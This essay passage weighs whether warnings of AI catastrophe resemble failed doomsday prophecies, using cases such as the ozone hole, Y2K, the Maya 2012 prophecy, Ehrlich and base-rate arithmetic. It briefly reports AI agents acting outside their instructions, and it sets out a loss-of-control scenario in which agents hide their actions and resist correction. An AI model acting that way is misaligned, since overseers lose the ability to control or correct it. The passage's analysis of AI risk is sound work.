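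For natural hazards, the best candidate for a near miss is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues mention that it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, although archaeologists have since found communities that came through it well. The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss with nuclear weapons. There is no similar near miss behind the failed prophecies of a hidden planet. The absence of near misses is less reassuring, though, when a danger would give no sign of itself until it killed everyone.

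### How people compile the lists

A list of failed doomsdays leaves out successes by design. This makes no difference to predictions of human extinction, since humanity still exists and none of them has come true. A complete list would probably be longer, because compilers miss forgotten prophets. Leaving out successes does matter when someone uses the list to judge warnings of disaster more generally. A prophet who correctly foretold the destruction of a city or a people might leave no record if the conquerors burned the books. The next section discusses this problem using the example of the Aztecs.

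Lists of failed predictions can also include real dangers that people averted. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the inhabitants repent, and God spares them. Jonah's prediction failed, but in the story the danger was real. Any failed prophet can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs independent evidence.

In a passage for *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo argues that doomsday warnings have a much better record when many relevant experts support them. Petillo lists four examples from memory and offers no evidence for the verdicts. Petillo judges that predictions that population growth would outrun food were false, and that the hole in the ozone layer was a real danger that international cooperation averted. Petillo also judges that climate change would probably have been disastrous without any action, and that nuclear war was a real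 danger that could still happen. With four cases, changing one verdict moves the success rate by 25 percentage points. The conclusion that such warnings usually concern threats to human existence is also too strong, since a disaster can be very serious without threatening extinction.

The ozone layer is nevertheless a good example of a danger averted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Chlorine levels later fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world in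 which production kept growing, and about two-thirds of the simulated ozone layer was gone by 2065. The case that the treaty averted this danger is strong because scientists had measured each step from the gases to the damage, and the trend turned after governments removed the cause. However, the original warning was about skin cancer and harm to living things, and people could act on it without expecting human extinction.

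The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the new year brought only minor failures. Sceptics argue that the repairs cannot explain why there were so few problems, because countries such as Italy and South Korea did far less and had little more trouble. Many small businesses also waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

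This comparison is useful but imperfect, because countries that started late relied less on old computer systems and could install corrected software that other people had already paid for. Some errors that programmers missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a date fault in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The programmers were therefore right that systems would go wrong if nobody repaired them. But the experience of the less prepared countries suggests that without repairs there would have been many expensive faults, and that predictions of the collapse of civilisation belong on the list of failures.

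## Is a warning about AI the same kind of claim as the 2012 prophecy?

The programmers who warned about Y2K could point to faulty code, while the promoters of 21 December 2012 started with a date and looked for a disaster to fit it. A warning about AI catastrophe has something in common with both. How closely it resembles each depends on who makes the claim, how the disaster would happen, what the relevant experts think, and whether evidence can count for or against it.

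### Four points of comparison

The 2012 prophecy came from people with no special knowledge of how the world might end. Even Michael Coe, whose textbook started it, was an archaeologist who mentioned the idea in passing. Many of the people who warn about AI build it, though that doesn't settle whether their warnings are true. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction but thought Coxon well placed to report what people inside those companies believe.

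Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls AI doom a story that the industry itself imposes. Claiming that a product could overpower humanity does advertise its power, but it is an unusual way to sell something. Thomas Edison, for example, campaigned in the 1880s against the dangers of alternating current, which a rival was selling, and insisted that his own direct current was safe.

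The two claims differ more clearly in their mechanisms. If the hidden planet failed to appear, a believer in the 2012 prophecy could switch to a solar storm and keep the date. AI warnings usually start from a mechanism and leave the date uncertain. In Paul Christiano's version, AI takes over AI research, training produces agents with the wrong goals, and people lose control of them. Researchers can study each step, and showing that agents reliably keep the goals their developers intend would remove most of the reason for worry.

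Palladium's history of technological apocalypses objects that people making such arguments jump from "possible in principle" to "soon". One of its examples is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive, which assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse. The objection is strongest against the last step, because nobody has yet seen an AI system overpower the people in charge of it, so estimates of how likely that is depend heavily on judgement.

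Warnings about AI have more expert support than the 2012 prophecy, which astronomers and specialists in Maya writing rejected almost unanimously. Physicists were similarly united in rejecting the fear behind a 2008 lawsuit, in which a man in Hawaii tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. AI researchers have no similar consensus that AI is safe. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay answering the economist Tyler Cowen, cites a survey by Katja Grace in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. But no one can predict what a future AI system will do the way an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be. The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that 5 to 10% is the right number.

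Anyone could check the 2012 claim by looking for the planet or by waiting. AI warnings are harder to check, but events can make them more or less likely to be true. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Four days after Forlini's report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of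 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So agents sometimes act outside their instructions, and their developers can be slow to notice. None of this shows that an AI system has tried to kill people or that a later one will. But if the models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, their safety today is little evidence that more capable models will be safe.

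### When experts were wrong

The comparison between AI warnings and the Maya prophecy is easy to rebut. Sceptics of AI risk have better precedents in secular warnings, where educated people reasoned from real weapons and trends but still got the outcome wrong.

Palladium dates the first popular prediction of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more of the damage than any other force. Clement Attlee, who later became prime minister, expected the same unless governments restrained air warfare. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived. Palladium estimates that about 7% of Europe's people died, roughly the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the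 seventeenth century.

The political scientist John Mueller continues the list into the nuclear age in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the leading scholars of international relations, said that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it". The Cold War ended about a decade later with almost no direct fighting between the great powers. In Mueller's account, people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and are now alarmed about AI.

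Other warnings came with calculations. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model called World3 to forecast collapse from pollution and resource depletion. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht argues that AI forecasters do the same thing, extending an exponential curve until everybody dies, with charts that make the forecast look objective. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that writers in the early 1970s thought four billion people were too many for the planet, which now has eight billion.

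Recht adds a criticism that doesn't apply to the earlier cases. AI scenarios draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, so Recht calls them "design documents, not forecasts". This is a good reason to give their writers less credit when a prediction comes true, since companies were spending enormous sums to make it come true. But it is no reason to worry less about the danger. A design document is decent evidence that somebody will try to build what it describes, and Recht thinks the technologists' desires "are what should scare us".

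These precedents weaken any argument that experts must be right because they can describe a plausible mechanism. They also suggest where such experts go wrong. Baldwin was right that bombers would reach the cities but underestimated how well societies endure bombing. Ehrlich, a zoologist, was right that population would keep growing but wrong about farming. AI researchers could likewise be right about what their systems will be able to do but wrong about how governments, companies and the public will respond.

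The failures are less complete than the sceptics suggest, though. *The Limits to Growth* predicted the crisis within a hundred years, or by about 2072. Palladium counts pollution as an apocalypse that never came, but also reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology during the 1970s, so people may have averted that disaster, as they did with the ozone hole. A nuclear war could still happen. Mueller endorses a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that explains why there has been no nuclear war, it is a reason to listen to warnings, because people rarely restrain an innovation unless someone has told them it is dangerous.

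The list is also short. Palladium's history covers about six such fears before AI: modern weapons in general, nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Even if all six count as failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/8 chance (12.5%) of coming true. The more sceptical version, which starts at 1%, gives 1/106, or a little under 1%.

People feared local harm from trains and electricity, but no one seems to have expected either to wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a telegraph lineman died on them in public in 1889. Yet people often claim that every new technology has raised fears of the end of the world. The investor Sarah Guo said at a conference in December 2024 that "everything from trains to electricity"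 had once had this reputation. A supporter of AI safety work looked for such fears and found none.

The search was informal and its author had taken a side in the debate, but Palladium, which is unsympathetic to AI warnings, reports the same absence. Its closest case from the nineteenth century is a worry that coal would run out and industry would collapse, which made almost no impression on the public. Guo's claim therefore looks false, but Mueller's has not been refuted. The search covered trains, electricity, the Large Hadron Collider, Y2K and nuclear power, but left out Ehrlich and the interwar fear of bombing, the cases where prominent and educated people did predict catastrophe.

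### The quarrel over reference classes

Each side can make the record of past warnings look good or bad by choosing which cases to count. When the 2022 critic compared AI warnings to announcements that God is coming, a commenter replied with three warnings that deserved attention. In 1942 a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in 10 years and perhaps in 100, and might cause human extinction. In January 2020 a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec ruler that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats. The ruler ignores the report because his priests have often warned, always wrongly, that the sun might not rise, and he loses his empire.

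The critic answered that the relevant class was narrower and included only claims that people must prepare for a godlike being or perish. Another reader thought the Aztec case fit even that description surprisingly well.

None of the three cases clearly supports warnings of extinction. The atomic bomb arrived within three years, but humanity is still here. Covid killed millions but did not come close to ending the species. Its place on the list is also in dispute, since the headline of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) treats it as a false alarm. The Aztec empire fell in 1521, but smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies contributed heavily to the Spanish victory. The three cases do show that a sudden disaster can follow a warning that sounds far-fetched.

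The Aztecs also show why nobody knows how many prophets have correctly foretold the ruin of their own people. The *Florentine Codex*, which a Spanish friar compiled with Aztec scholars decades after the conquest, lists eight omens of the Spaniards' arrival. These may record real forebodings, or people may have made them up after the conquest. Almost no Aztec books from before the conquest survive to settle the question.

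*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives two conflicting base rates for the risk from AI. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of 0%. The essay also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier one, and the earlier one disappeared each time, which gives 100%. It uses the pair to show that choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other way of thinking about AI. It calls trading such comparisons back and forth "reference class tennis".

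Both comparison classes, past inventions and past species, have faults. A printing press does not pursue goals, so a long run of safe inventions may be weak evidence about an invention that does. The count of species is imprecise because an ancestor that gradually evolved into its descendant was not wiped out by it. No earlier species designed its successor, or could test it and switch it off.

Some reference classes are still better than others. The most useful ones group claims by features that affect whether they are true. A computer system's ability to plan and act by itself affects whether it can escape human control, but the messianic tone of a warning does not. The cases should also involve the same kind of outcome, so a record of epidemics is a poor guide to extinction. Whoever compiles the class has to choose the cases without regard to how they turned out. People seldom call a warning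 a panic unless they think it was false, so any list of panics will have a failure rate close to 100%. CSIS relies on such a list when it describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

Single examples are even weaker evidence. Some opponents of AI regulation point out that people once feared coffee, but everyone already knows that some fears are groundless and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. A fair sample of warnings would show which mistake is more common, and nobody has collected one.

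These standards conflict, since the cases most similar to advanced AI are also the fewest. A reasonable response is to use several classes and weight them. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the religious prophecies, with a base rate of 0.5%, and to a class of secular warnings, with a base rate of 10%. The average is 5.25%, so adding the prophecies roughly halves the estimate. Even if their base rate were zero, the average would only fall to 5%.

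### Dates and probabilities

The Maya prophecy failed in a single day because its believers named the day and were certain the world would end then. A safe decade would not disprove a warning of a 10% risk over that decade, because even if the warning were correct, the decade would pass safely nine times in ten.

Suppose you are evenly split between two views, that the risk over the next ten years is 10% and that it is zero. Ten years later everyone is alive. The first view gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 1, so your confidence in the warning becomes

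(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

If the forecaster repeated the warning every decade, you would have to survive for about 280 years before your confidence fell to 5%. Bolder claims lose credit much faster:

| Risk that the forecaster claims | Confidence after ten safe years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% over the decade | 47% |
| 10% every year | 26% |
| 20% every year | 10% |
| 90% over the decade | 9% |

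Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and Buck Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" were both estimates for a single year, and neither man said the risk would be the same in later years. If someone started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Shlegeris's figure was right and a 50% chance that the risk was zero, one safe year would lower their confidence in his figure to about 44%.

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* explains why a run of safe outcomes can mislead. A doctor advises a patient against taking an untested drug. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against a higher dose, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm, and laughs at the doctor for seeming to be wrong every time. The patient then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned that one of the doses might kill the patient, without predicting which one.

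The essay also accepts that some repeated warnings deserve to lose credibility. If someone warns before every election that one party will abolish democracy, the danger has no reason to grow between elections, and each normal election is evidence against the warning. AI is closer to the drug example than to the election example if its risk grows as systems become more capable. More capable systems very probably could do more damage. But the drug example assumes that a lethal dose exists, and the dispute is over whether AI has an equivalent.

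Sceptics complain that this reasoning allows a forecaster to put off the disaster forever. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, the people who gave a 10% risk can claim to have been "90 percent right". Palladium observes that the most careful writers speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known author of AI warnings, refuses to give dates. When readers of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* took its title as a prediction, its authors explained that 2027 was only the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

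It is fair to ask forecasters for a date at which they would admit a mistake, and some have given one. The writer who searched for fears of trains and electricity conceded that it will be fair to accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists within ten years at most, by about 2035. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast stays open until 2043. These dates apply to how capable AI becomes. An honest forecaster cannot give one for the 10% risk estimate, because a single safe decade would not refute it.

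A better test is how accurate the same person's forecasts are on questions that will be settled sooner. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Bets can help, but only on events that people would survive, since otherwise no one could collect. One sceptic challenged a forecaster, who had given AGI a 25% chance by 2027, to bet on employment in office jobs. The sceptic wanted an early deadline because a distant one would be impractical.

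Christiano expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI systems do the work, and this is the forecast people can check soonest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. If AI does nearly all the research for a year or two and progress hardly speeds up, the case for a sudden loss of control will be much weaker. If progress does speed up, Christiano will have been right about the first step, and the dispute will then be about whether agents hide their actions and resist correction more or less often as they become more capable.
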